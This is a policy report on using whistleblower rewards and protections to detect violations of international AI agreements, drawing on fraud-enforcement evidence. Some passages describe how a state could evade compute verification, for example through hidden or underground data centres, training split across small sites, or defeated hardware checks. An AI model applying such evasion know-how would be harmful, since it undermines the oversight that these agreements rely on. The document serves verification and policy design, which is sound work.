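# Whistleblower incentives for detecting violations of international AI agreements

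## What an AI agreement would forbid and what insiders could report

Whistleblower incentives are the rewards, protections and private channels that encourage people with inside knowledge to report wrongdoing. Governments have used them mainly against fraud. Researchers who study the control of artificial intelligence have proposed using them to detect when states violate international agreements on AI development and use.

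An AI agreement is an agreement between states that limits AI development or use, or sets conditions on it. A violation is any act that the agreement forbids, including making a false declaration or tampering with the equipment that checks compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the member states can judge each other's compliance, from satellite photographs to inspectors in a server hall. The verification body is the agency or group of states that does the checking, and the inspected state is the one it checks. Verification matters to governments because a state that restrains itself alone can fall behind. A state that would accept a limit if its rival kept to it has little reason to sign if it cannot tell whether the rival is complying.

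A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Whistleblowers need not work for an AI company and can be contractors or even local residents who notice something suspicious (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). A tip is a whistleblower's report. A whistleblower programme is an office that receives and investigates tips and offers rewards or protection to the people who send them.

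An insider may work for a state-backed lab, meaning an AI developer that a government owns, funds, directs or shields. A private company counts as one if its government helps it hide a data centre from inspectors. Someone who reports a violation at such a lab is also reporting on the state, which could use its police and courts against them.

That makes it important to keep the sender's identity secret, through either anonymity or confidentiality. Anonymity means that the recipient of a tip does not know who sent it, while confidentiality means that the recipient knows but keeps the name secret. A leak at the receiving office cannot expose an anonymous sender, but the office will struggle to question or pay that person. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that employees report in person, which allows only confidentiality.

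### What the proposed agreements would limit

Most proposals start from computing power ("compute"). Developing a leading ("frontier") model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inspectors can count chips, but data and algorithms take up very little space and are much easier to hide. Wasil and colleagues therefore focus on unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Training might be unauthorised because it exceeds an agreed number of arithmetic operations or lacks a licence, and a data centre might be unauthorised because it has more capacity than the agreement allows. They estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with roughly 10^25 operations.

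A compute threshold is a proxy for danger, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that they chose it partly because it makes the verification problem easy to explain. Chips improve and algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, so Baker and colleagues doubt that states could maintain any fixed limit indefinitely. A project that needs fewer chips presumably needs fewer people too, which would leave fewer insiders who could report a violation.

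Other proposed rules concern what happens to a model during and after training. Baker and colleagues give examples:

- Developers test frontier models regularly for risks to international security.
- They stop further development or large-scale deployment while a model's risks remain unmanageable.
- They publish the existence of each frontier model, the compute that went into it or its evaluation results.
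- States restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes.

Checking compliance is largely the same job for all of these rules, though they look very different. It means establishing which models, data and code a developer really used, then running the relevant tests on them. Small projects mostly fall outside this scheme. Baker and colleagues think personnel-based checks would probably fail against small-scale deployment, because so few people need to take part.

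### Where agreements stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement between states puts a binding limit on frontier AI development. The United States and China have come closer to talking about one. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that after a summit in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, though the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. In November, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to the US treasury secretary, the two countries had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This principle concerns how AI is used and does not restrict training.

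In September, by contrast, members of the G20 group of major economies backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). The accompanying "AI Prosperity Compact" relies on voluntary support from companies and research institutions.

AI lab employees and the British government are pressing for more. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check them, and bad actors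 are kept from getting AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). According to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Britain needs the support of the US and China for this.

There is no record of tips about AI treaty violations, so evidence on how such reporting might work has to come from other fields.

### Three kinds of violation, and who would know

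Baker and colleagues assume that, under an agreement, organisations with large amounts of AI compute would first declare, in confidence, which chip clusters they own and what they run on them. Anyone trying to cheat would then have three options.

**False declarations about known work.** The developer declares a project but misdescribes it, for example by misreporting how it trained a model or how the model scored on a safety test. Baker and colleagues include a slightly different case under the same heading, in which the developer truthfully declares something the rules forbid, such as training data containing prohibited biological sequences, and hopes nobody notices.

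**Undeclared use of known computers.** The verification body knows about the data centre, and the developer has accounted for most of its chip time. The developer uses the rest for a training run it has not declared.

**Hidden computers** use undeclared chips, which may be in a secret building, in a concealed part of a declared data centre, or spread across many small sites that work together.

If the verification body can rule out all three, then every large use of AI compute complies, although someone could still combine several small violations. A cheater needs only one gap, so they will look for the weakest check.

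Each kind of violation leaves a different set of people with knowledge of it. The table condenses a list by Baker and colleagues.

| Kind of violation | Researchers and engineers who would know | Others who would know |
|---|---|---|
| False declarations about known work | Those on the declared project, who could notice false claims about a model's origin, outputs or test results; those who defeat technical checks | Executives, managers and government officials who discuss, order or coordinate the violation |
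| Undeclared use of known computers | Those on the secret project, or on a permitted project altered to hide it; those who defeat technical checks | The same executives, managers and officials; staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
| Hidden computers | Those on the secret project, or on a permitted project altered to hide it; those who divert chips or break the locks on them | The same executives, managers and officials; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; people who design and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

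In theory, insiders should help most in detecting hidden computers, because a hidden data centre involves builders, guards, suppliers and accountants, many of whom have no particular loyalty to the lab. Knowledge of a false declaration, by contrast, can stay within a research team and its chain of command.

An insider can know a fact that reveals a violation without recognizing its importance. A guard may know that a building is full of chips, but has probably never heard whether the building was declared. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see the parts of a declaration that cover their own work, so that they can spot a mismatch. Without some such measure, the last row of the table overstates the number of potential whistleblowers.

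Developing a large AI model can involve hundreds of people or more. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. These were also open commercial projects with no reason to keep the team small. A state planning a violation could pick a few well-vetted people and watch them closely. Wasil and colleagues identify secrecy and a small organisation as the way to evade whistleblowers.

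As AI systems take over engineering work, a secret project will need even fewer engineers, though Baker and colleagues expect that leaders, data centre staff and people overseeing deployed systems could remain. If they are right, the number of people who could report false declarations will fall faster than the number who could report hidden buildings. They also tentatively suggest requiring developers to train AI systems used for engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer who wanted to cheat would first need someone to remove that training, and that person could become a whistleblower.

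Defeating hardware-level checks would probably require hardware security specialists, which makes them potential witnesses. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. A verification body could plausibly identify most of the leading ones in advance and offer them a way to report violations.

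### What technical checks show and what they miss

Technical checks can reveal a lot without help from insiders. Security features in AI chips could record what each chip has run, which would give more complete information than any other method, but current versions can probably be hacked, and a verification body may not trust the chips' manufacturer. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, partly avoid these problems, but they measure computation indirectly, so a modest amount of undeclared work can fall within the margin of error. Satellites can photograph objects less than a metre across and detect the heat from large computing sites. A state can respond by building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or placing the data centre inside a power plant, where its electricity use attracts no attention. Developers can also split training across many small sites,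 which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. Even a sharp photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing from outside, even with espionage.

An insider may already know those details, so three reports on verification include both whistleblowers and staff interviews among their methods. Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers as one of ten methods and treat interviews as part of inspections of AI developers. Scher and Thiergart value both because they can test loosely worded promises that no instrument could measure, such as a commitment to follow certain safety practices. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, three of which rely on people: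 whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work.

Insiders can also expose attempts to defeat the other checks. An interviewee with experience of hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally notice a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several layers of approval. Satellites might miss a data centre on the seabed, but few firms know how to build one, and their employees could report it. Such a tip might then justify a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site.

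The reports differ on how much a whistleblower programme needs the inspected state's help. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing, along with satellites and financial intelligence, as something a state can encourage on its own. Baker and colleagues agree that a programme could run without the inspected state's cooperation, but they think it would lose some of its most useful features, especially regular contact with employees. I expect the loss to be greatest at a state-backed lab, whose government has the strongest reasons to obstruct.

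The other parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as the member states of nuclear inspection bodies do.

Scher and Thiergart give whistleblower programmes and interviews their top feasibility rating, "High", and estimate that states could design and set up either in less than a year. "High" means that they know of no major technological hurdle. The estimate assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and express low confidence in most of the ratings. The rating covers how quickly someone could open an office for tips, but not whether anyone would use it. Self-reported evaluations, in which a developer announces its own test results, get the same rating and timescale, even though Scher and Thiergart note that these provide very little confidence on their own.

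Harack and colleagues consider personnel-based checks too insecure and potentially too unreliable to verify an agreement on their own, but worth using alongside other methods because states could start them quickly. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful and count a whistleblower programme as a full layer of verification, but they concede that a determined state might divide up the work so thoroughly, and choose its people so well, that every accomplice would lie.

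## How an employee decides whether to report

An engineer who learns that a training run breaks an AI agreement can tell someone or keep quiet. In a simple model of that choice, the engineer reports when

*m* + *pR* > *qL*

Here *m* is the moral and social value that the engineer places on reporting, measured in money. It includes a clear conscience and other people's respect, minus the disapproval of friends and colleagues, so it can be negative. The engineer receives the reward *R* only if the tip succeeds, which has probability *p*. The chance of retaliation is *q*, and *L* is the resulting loss, such as a ruined career.

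Few people would calculate this sum explicitly, but it helps distinguish the effects of different policies. Baker and colleagues suggest several of the tools in the table, as does *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026).

| Tool | Term it moves | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a larger share of the fine | Raises *R* | Worth nothing to someone who expects the tip to fail |
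| Hiring enough investigators to follow up tips | Raises *p* | Staff have to hear about the results |
| Banning retaliation | Lowers *q* | Someone must be able to enforce the ban against the employer |
| Accepting tips anonymously, or in person at a secure building | Lowers *q* | Anonymity can also lower *p*, since investigators cannot easily question the sender |
| Offering compensation, visas or witness protection | Lowers *L* | May not cover relatives who stay behind |
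| Giving staff moral or social reasons to report | Raises *m* | Hard to do inside a lab whose managers object |

All of these terms are the employee's own estimates. An office that acts on half its tips does not raise *p* if it never tells anyone, which is one reason Beri and Baker want such an office to publicise itself and collect endorsements from officials and industry leaders. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) points out that an auditor who investigates an organisation soon after receiving a confidential report can expose the sender without naming them. *q* therefore stays well above zero if only a handful of people knew about the violation.

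Suppose an engineer's tip has a 10% chance of success (*p* = 0.1) and would earn $10 million if it succeeded, so the expected reward is $1 million. The chance of retaliation is 60% (*q* = 0.6) and it would cost the engineer $3 million, so the expected loss is $1.8 million. The engineer reports only if doing so is worth more than $800,000 to them for its own sake.

A whistleblower programme could close the gap by raising the reward to $18 million. It could instead keep the reward the same and cut the chance of retaliation to a third, which lowers the expected loss to $1 million. The expected reward and expected loss are then equal before counting *m*, so even a slight moral preference for reporting is enough to favour it. Protection also helps people whose tips fail and who therefore receive no reward.

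If anything, this calculation overstates the appeal of rewards. It treats a 10% chance of $10 million as equal to a certain $1 million, but most people would prefer the certain $1 million. The loss could also be far larger than $3 million. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Meta had offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. With *L* at $30 million and the same odds, the break-even reward would be $180 million. A government can also imprison the employee, a loss with no obvious dollar value.

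### How large the reward should be

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2016) worked out what reward a government should offer. In the model, an employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee decides whether to report it, although reporting brings the employee some personal harm. The employee can also make a false report, which has some chance of succeeding.

The employer compares the gain from a violation with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the fine is $100 million, an employer who would gain $30 million complies only if that chance is above 30%. For a gain of $60 million, it must be above 60%. The government can raise the chance by offering larger rewards, which persuade employees who have more to lose by reporting. So the best reward is larger when the violator would gain more or the whistleblower has more to lose.

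A follow-up model in *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) implies that minor violations may require larger rewards than serious ones, because the law often sets lower fines for them and a higher chance of being reported has to make up the difference. The model also implies that a young employee at a start-up may need a larger reward than a car worker about to retire, since the younger person has more future jobs to lose. A tip that is likely to fail also needs a larger reward, just as in the decision rule, where halving *p* doubles the *R* the employee requires.

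For AI violations, both the violator's gain and the whistleblower's losses are large. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying whistleblowers more than the 10–30% of the fine that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays, unless the fines are large enough to make up for a lower share.

The reward must stay below the fine, however. If the fine were $10 million and the reward $12 million, a lab and one of its employees could stage a violation, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the remaining $2 million. An agreement between states may not impose fines, in which case a programme would need another way to set the reward and its upper limit.

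False reports weaken deterrence when they succeed. Suppose that an employer who breaks the law has a 40% chance of paying a $100 million fine, and an employer who obeys it has none. Breaking the law then adds $40 million in expected fines, which is enough to deter an employer who would gain $30 million from it. If false reports give the law-abiding employer a 20% chance of paying, breaking the law adds only $20 million, which no longer deters that employer. Beri and Baker conclude that false tips do little harm to compliance, however many an office receives, provided that it rarely believes them.

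Givati argues that the government should raise the reward as false reports become more likely to succeed, because a larger reward brings in true reports faster than false ones. Once false reports are too likely to succeed, this no longer works and the best reward is zero. The best reward is also zero when an employee would lose a great deal by reporting. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, explain that this second cutoff depends on how the employee's loss compares with the damage from the violation. Governments would presumably sign an AI agreement to prevent very great damage, so the second cutoff should matter less there than in tax fraud. The cutoff for false reports could matter more, because a rival state might plant false reports.

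Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino find in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that severe retaliation calls for both larger rewards and tougher penalties for lying, and that the scheme fails where whistleblowers have weak protection and courts often get the facts wrong. Whistleblowers inside a state-backed lab will often have weak protection, so a reward scheme there would depend heavily on how accurately the verification body, acting in place of a court, could tell true tips from false ones.

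Bigus and Momsen also object that Givati's model leaves out the harm public exposure does to a company's reputation. This harm itself deters violations, so the best reward is probably smaller than the model implies. The same should hold for a government that cares about being caught, though unfounded accusations can damage reputations too.

### Why motives matter

*An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) asks how a regulator should treat people who report for reasons other than a reward. It considers three motives: clearing one's conscience, improving social welfare and imposing costs on the employer. The regulator chooses how readily to pursue tips and how severely to punish the wrongdoers it catches. Heyes and Kapur found that the best policy depends on the motive, but that the regulator generally should neither impose the maximum penalty nor routinely pursue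 every complaint, even when pursuit costs nothing.

The employee's motive determines what *m* depends on in the decision rule. People who want a clear conscience may get it by telling someone, whatever the office does next. People who want to do good care whether the tip succeeds and what follows. If they fear that a proven violation would wreck the agreement or start a confrontation between nuclear powers, a harsher penalty could make them less willing to report. Someone with a grudge would welcome the harsher penalty and might report a trivial breach to trigger it.

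### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied the motives and fears of real whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. They excluded cases from before 1970, and the sample runs from 1978 to 2020 and covers 15 industries. Each case typically took 90 to 180 minutes of research in interviews, newspapers and academic work, and they recorded the findings in 58 fields covering the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what happened.

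They preferred to leave a field blank rather than guess, so many results are ranges. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the upper one also includes every unclear case.

| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| **Motives** | |
| Moral concern | 87–100% |
| A grudge | 33–63% |
| Prospect of protection or anonymity | 27–37% |
| Money | 27% |
| Social standing | 3–37% |
| **Fears and doubts** | |
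| Social cost | 47–77% |
| Retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the tip | 40–83% |
| Legal consequences | 17–60% |
| Harm to the organisation | 7–17% |
| **What happened** | |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

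The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his forties at an organisation with more than 10,000 employees. At least 90% were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were executives or mid-level staff. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing. Half first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, though the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years.

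Only four people (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it: Chelsea Manning, who leaked American military documents to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to the news site The Intercept.

The figure for money is weak evidence of how many people a large reward would bring forward, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers reported through a formal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker found one case in which money might have been the only motive, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

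All 30 people in the sample had reported something, with some success, so the fears in the table are ones that people overcame. Beri and Baker also looked for information about colleagues who stayed silent and used it when judging motives, but they found too little to publish separately. The sample cannot show how many people each fear stops from reporting, which is what someone designing a whistleblower programme most needs to know.

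The cases are also famous, and anonymous whistleblowers make poorer news stories, so the 13% almost certainly understates the demand for anonymity. Beri and Baker agree, and add that distress may have kept some people from thinking through whether to stay anonymous. Fame could also distort the retaliation figure, since a sacked engineer gets more coverage than one who reports a problem and goes back to work. The 60% chance of retaliation in the invented example falls within the range they found, but that doesn't confirm it. Even without any bias, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

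Most of the cases (73%) took place in the United States, which has an independent press and laws that protect some whistleblowers. The sample includes more government wrongdoing than most research on corporate fraud, with 43% of cases in the public sector and 20% in intelligence. This makes it somewhat more relevant to state-backed labs, but mostly to American ones.

The finding on moral motives has better support than the rest. Beri and Baker cite an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their top motives even though their lawsuits could have earned them 15–25% of the money recovered. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz on survey answers from more than 42,000 US government employees. Moral concerns predicted reporting better than fear of reprisal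 did. People may describe their motives too favourably in surveys, and American civil servants do not usually risk prison by reporting misconduct to the proper office. Still, a programme that relied on *R* alone would probably ignore the main reason people come forward.

### From one insider to many

A verification body needs only one person to report. If each of *n* insiders has the same chance of reporting, and each decides independently, the chance of at least one tip is

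1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* now means one person's chance of reporting, not the tip's chance of success. The formula works out the chance that everybody stays silent and subtracts it from one. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting over the life of a project, 200 insiders give about an 87% chance of at least one tip, while 15 insiders give about 14%. An even chance takes 69 people.

The 1% is only an illustration and could be far too high, in which case large violations would be harder to detect than this calculation suggests. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses the same expression to model how secrets leak, and estimates *p* from three exposed scandals: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use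 of unsound forensic tests. The estimates range from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to about 2.5 in 10,000 for the FBI. With 200 insiders, the probability of a leak would be about 5% a year at the FBI rate and less than 0.1% at the PRISM rate.

Grimes chose assumptions that push these estimates down. For PRISM, Grimes counts all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing the secret. If only 300 had known, the estimate would be about 100 times higher. But all three secrets came out, and a sample without any successful cover-ups tends to overstate how often people talk. The estimates also include accidental leaks. They are too rough to forecast anything about an AI lab, but they show how much the 87% depends on a number that nobody has measured.

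Independence is just as doubtful.

**Shared fear.** When people in a lab see a colleague dismissed or arrested, they all become more cautious, which reduces the advantage of having many insiders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each insider has a 2% chance of reporting in half of all secret projects, and no chance in the other half because everyone there is too frightened. The average is still 1%, but with 200 insiders the chance of a tip falls from 87% to about 49%, because extra witnesses don't help in the frightened half. With 15 insiders, it falls only from 14% to 13%.

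Governments know how to create such conditions. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the NSA responded to Snowden's leaks by treating every person as a security risk, monitoring staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. At Los Alamos, where American scientists developed the atomic bomb in the 1940s, staff lived on site without contact with the outside world.

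Fear can also keep colleagues from confirming a report. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this for hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Colleagues who support a report gain if managers accept it and suffer if managers reject it, so their choice depends on how many others they expect to speak up. Giving evidence also invites questions about the witness's own conduct. Protecting the original whistleblower does not remove that risk for colleagues, and in the model it can increase the number of reports without increasing the number that managers accept.

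Ercole's result is theoretical, and an outside inspector would not share a hospital manager's reasons for rejecting a report. But engineers who helped hide a training run would face the same problem when the inspector interviewed them. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify, modelled on the leniency competition authorities offer members of price-fixing cartels.

An employer who plans a violation can avoid hiring people who seem likely to report it. In *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, De Mot and Mungan (2024) build a model in which larger rewards increase this screening. The employer turns down a productive worker if the expected fine from that worker's possible report exceeds the profit the worker would bring. They concede that direct evidence of such hiring is hard to find because managers have reason to hide it, though former whistleblowers say they have trouble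 getting new jobs. A secret military project would screen its staff even without rewards. If screening cut each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.1%, 200 insiders would give about an 18% chance of a tip.

Managers can also reduce the number of insiders by telling staff less. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Zheng and Nan in which moderate rewards work as intended, but very large ones lead managers to stop sharing information about defects with the workers who could report or fix them. A reward meant to raise each insider's probability of reporting (*p*) can therefore reduce the number of insiders (*n*).

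In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) used a bargaining game to test whether people are less likely to speak up when someone else could. One player offered to divide a pot of money among the others, but only some of them, the insiders, knew its size. When the pot was small, insiders gained by revealing its size, because outsiders might otherwise reject an offer that looked unfair. When it was large, only altruism gave insiders a reason to speak. About 60% of insiders revealed the size when nobody else could. The share fell to 20% when a second insider could reveal it and altruism was the only motive.

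A second witness can make detection less likely. If an insider has a 60% chance of reporting when alone but only a 20% chance when another insider also knows, two insiders deciding independently have a 36% chance of producing at least one report. Brink, Eller and Gan (2015), in *Reporting Fraud*, found a similar effect in an experiment on managers' willingness to report fraud. Managers were more likely to report if no one else knew, but only when the evidence was strong.

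These experiments involved much lower stakes than reporting on a government, and neither shows how 200 people would behave. But Choo and colleagues saw no such drop when speaking up was in the insiders' own interest, which suggests that a reward could stop people from waiting for each other. Competition might also make them report sooner. Bigus and Momsen note that an insider whose reward grows with the damage has a reason to delay, especially if no other insider is likely to claim the money first.

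## Money rewards and their record in fraud enforcement

Most of the evidence on the effects of rewards outside the laboratory comes from two American laws. Under the False Claims Act, a private person sues a company that has cheated the government and keeps part of the money recovered. Under the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, a person reports to the SEC, which brings the case and pays the whistleblower a share of the sanctions.

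### Suing on the government's behalf

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were defrauding the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986 after abuses by defence contractors. A company that breaks it now owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, describe how a whistleblower's suit, known as a *qui tam* action, proceeds:

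1. The whistleblower files a complaint with a federal court "under seal", which keeps it secret from the company. A whistleblower who discusses the case in public can lose it.
2. The Department of Justice investigates, together with the agency that lost the money. It has 60 days but can ask for six-month extensions, and most cases stay sealed for about two years.
3. The department decides whether to join the case, and does so about a quarter of the time. If it declines, the whistleblower can carry on alone.
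4. The court lifts the seal and the two sides litigate, for 1.3 years on average.
5. The case ends, with or without a settlement. A successful whistleblower receives 15–25% of the recovery if the department joined and 25–30% if it did not.

A hospital that overbills the government by $10 million could owe $30 million before penalties. The whistleblower would get $4.5–7.5 million of that with the department's help, or $7.5–9 million without it.

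The act bars suits that copy an earlier suit or rest on facts that are already public or already the subject of government action. Even so, whistleblowers filed 12,643 suits between 1987 and 2018, 71% of all suits under the act, and received more than $7 billion.

### Reporting to the SEC

Whistleblowers who go to the SEC do not bring their own lawsuits. If a tip leads to an enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions, the agency posts a notice online, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply for an award (SEC, *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*). Staff make a preliminary recommendation, and the commission grants or refuses the award. Awards for an action must total 10–30% of the money collected.

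The whistleblower must offer original information voluntarily, so someone who waits until investigators ask about the matter gets nothing. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), important information and continued help raise the award percentage, while taking part in the misconduct, delaying unreasonably or interfering with the company's own reporting system lowers it. If none of those faults applies and the maximum award would be $5 million or less, meaning the SEC collects up to about $16.7 million, it normally pays the full 30%.

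Chicago Booth describes a larger case in which a former surgeon reported a kickback scheme at the medical-device maker Zimmer Biomet. The company paid a $30 million penalty, and the surgeon received $4.5 million, 15% of that amount.

The SEC pays awards from a fund of money collected from violators, which held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. But a whistleblower's percentage applies only to what the agency collects. That month, the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas, but it paid nothing at the time because it had not collected anything.

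The programme now pays much less than it did at its peak. The table combines figures from the SEC's reports; Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*; the law firm Troutman (2025); and Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Total awarded | People awarded | Whistleblower tips | Tips without the two most prolific senders |
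|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | 18,354 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | 24,980 | under 11,000 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | about 27,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | – | – |

The last column excludes tips from two people who sent more than half of all tips in 2024 and over 40% in 2025. Without those tips, the total hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, then rose by more than a third in 2025.

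A single $279 million award in May 2023 accounts for nearly half of that year's total. One large award does not explain the fall in 2025, because even without the largest case of 2024, which paid $98 million, that year's awards come to more than two and a half times the 2025 total. The SEC also refused more people, issuing final denials to 275 in fiscal 2025. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) puts the share of claims granted at about 15.6%, down from 34.5% the year before.

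The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By early August it had awarded $88 million, nearly 90% of it to three people. Judging by the year's final total, it awarded about $70 million more in the last two months.

Whistleblower awards may well stay below their old level. In fiscal 2026 the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion across all its cases (SEC, 2026). Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case, the SEC had collected the full amount, and every award had been the maximum 30%, awards would have totaled about $330 million.

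The office that runs the programme is small. In 2024 it had 18 attorneys plus other staff, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Since then the wider agency has merged field offices and disbanded some enforcement units, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. Meanwhile, tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds reached a record 53,753 in fiscal 2025 (Orrick InfoBytes, 2026).

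### Whether rewards bring more fraud to light

These totals don't show that rewards work, because some of the people who collected millions might have reported without a reward. To measure the effect of the money, researchers need to compare people who could earn a reward with similar people who could earn less or nothing.

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009). False Claims Act rewards are available only for exposing fraud against the government, so whistleblowers are much more likely to qualify for them in health care, where the government pays a large share of the bills. If rewards matter, employees should reveal a larger share of frauds in health care than in other industries.

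For "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started from shareholder lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, discarded the weak ones, and were left with 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to establish who first brought the fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The employees' share was 41% in health care and 14% in all other industries, and the gap held up when they controlled for differences between industries.

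This is suggestive, but it only compares shares of detected frauds. If two industries each had 100 frauds, employees might reveal ten in both, while other people revealed 15 in the first and 60 in the second. The employees' share would then be 40% in the first and 14% in the second, almost exactly the gap in the study, even though employees were equally likely to speak up in both. Nothing suggests that this happened in health care, but the data can't rule it out because nobody knows how many frauds went undetected.

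The sample also contains only 27 cases that employees revealed. Dyck and colleagues report that successful whistleblowers under the act collected $46.7 million on average, but that average covers only three people, who received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Dey and colleagues had far more cases and a cleaner test. They used 5,138 whistleblower suits filed under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012, and three appeals-court rulings that made suing more lucrative in some parts of the country. The first, in 1994, reduced the Department of Justice's power over settlements in cases it had not joined. The second, in 2002, let whistleblowers recover more than the damages in their original complaint, and the third, in 2007, allowed penalties far larger than the damages. Each ruling bound only the courts in its own region, so Dey and colleagues could compare the change in those courts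 with the change elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9% more suits. Filings in other courts did not fall, so whistleblowers were probably not just moving their suits to more favorable courts. The department investigated the average suit 36.5% longer, and the share of suits it joined rose by 3.2% and the share that settled by 3%.

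Dey and colleagues take the longer investigations as a sign that the extra suits contained valuable information, since the department can drop a weak case quickly. The additional settlements also suggest this, but they could also be because larger penalties give a company more reason to settle, whatever the quality of the evidence.

The 6.9% is the effect of making an existing reward somewhat larger. It is weak evidence of what would happen if a government introduced a reward where none existed, which is the situation for AI agreements. The study also leaves out roughly 2,500 suits from those years that remained under seal.

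Rewards can also make up for lost income. In the same study, whistleblowers earned up to $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for about 21 years. Most of these whistleblowers were rank-and-file employees, who had far less pay to lose than a leading AI researcher.

### Whether rewards prevent fraud

An AI agreement would work best if no one broke it, so how well rewards deter would-be violators matters more than how many tips they produce. Deterrence is also harder to measure, because if rewards lead to both more detection and more prevention of fraud, the number of known cases could go up or down.

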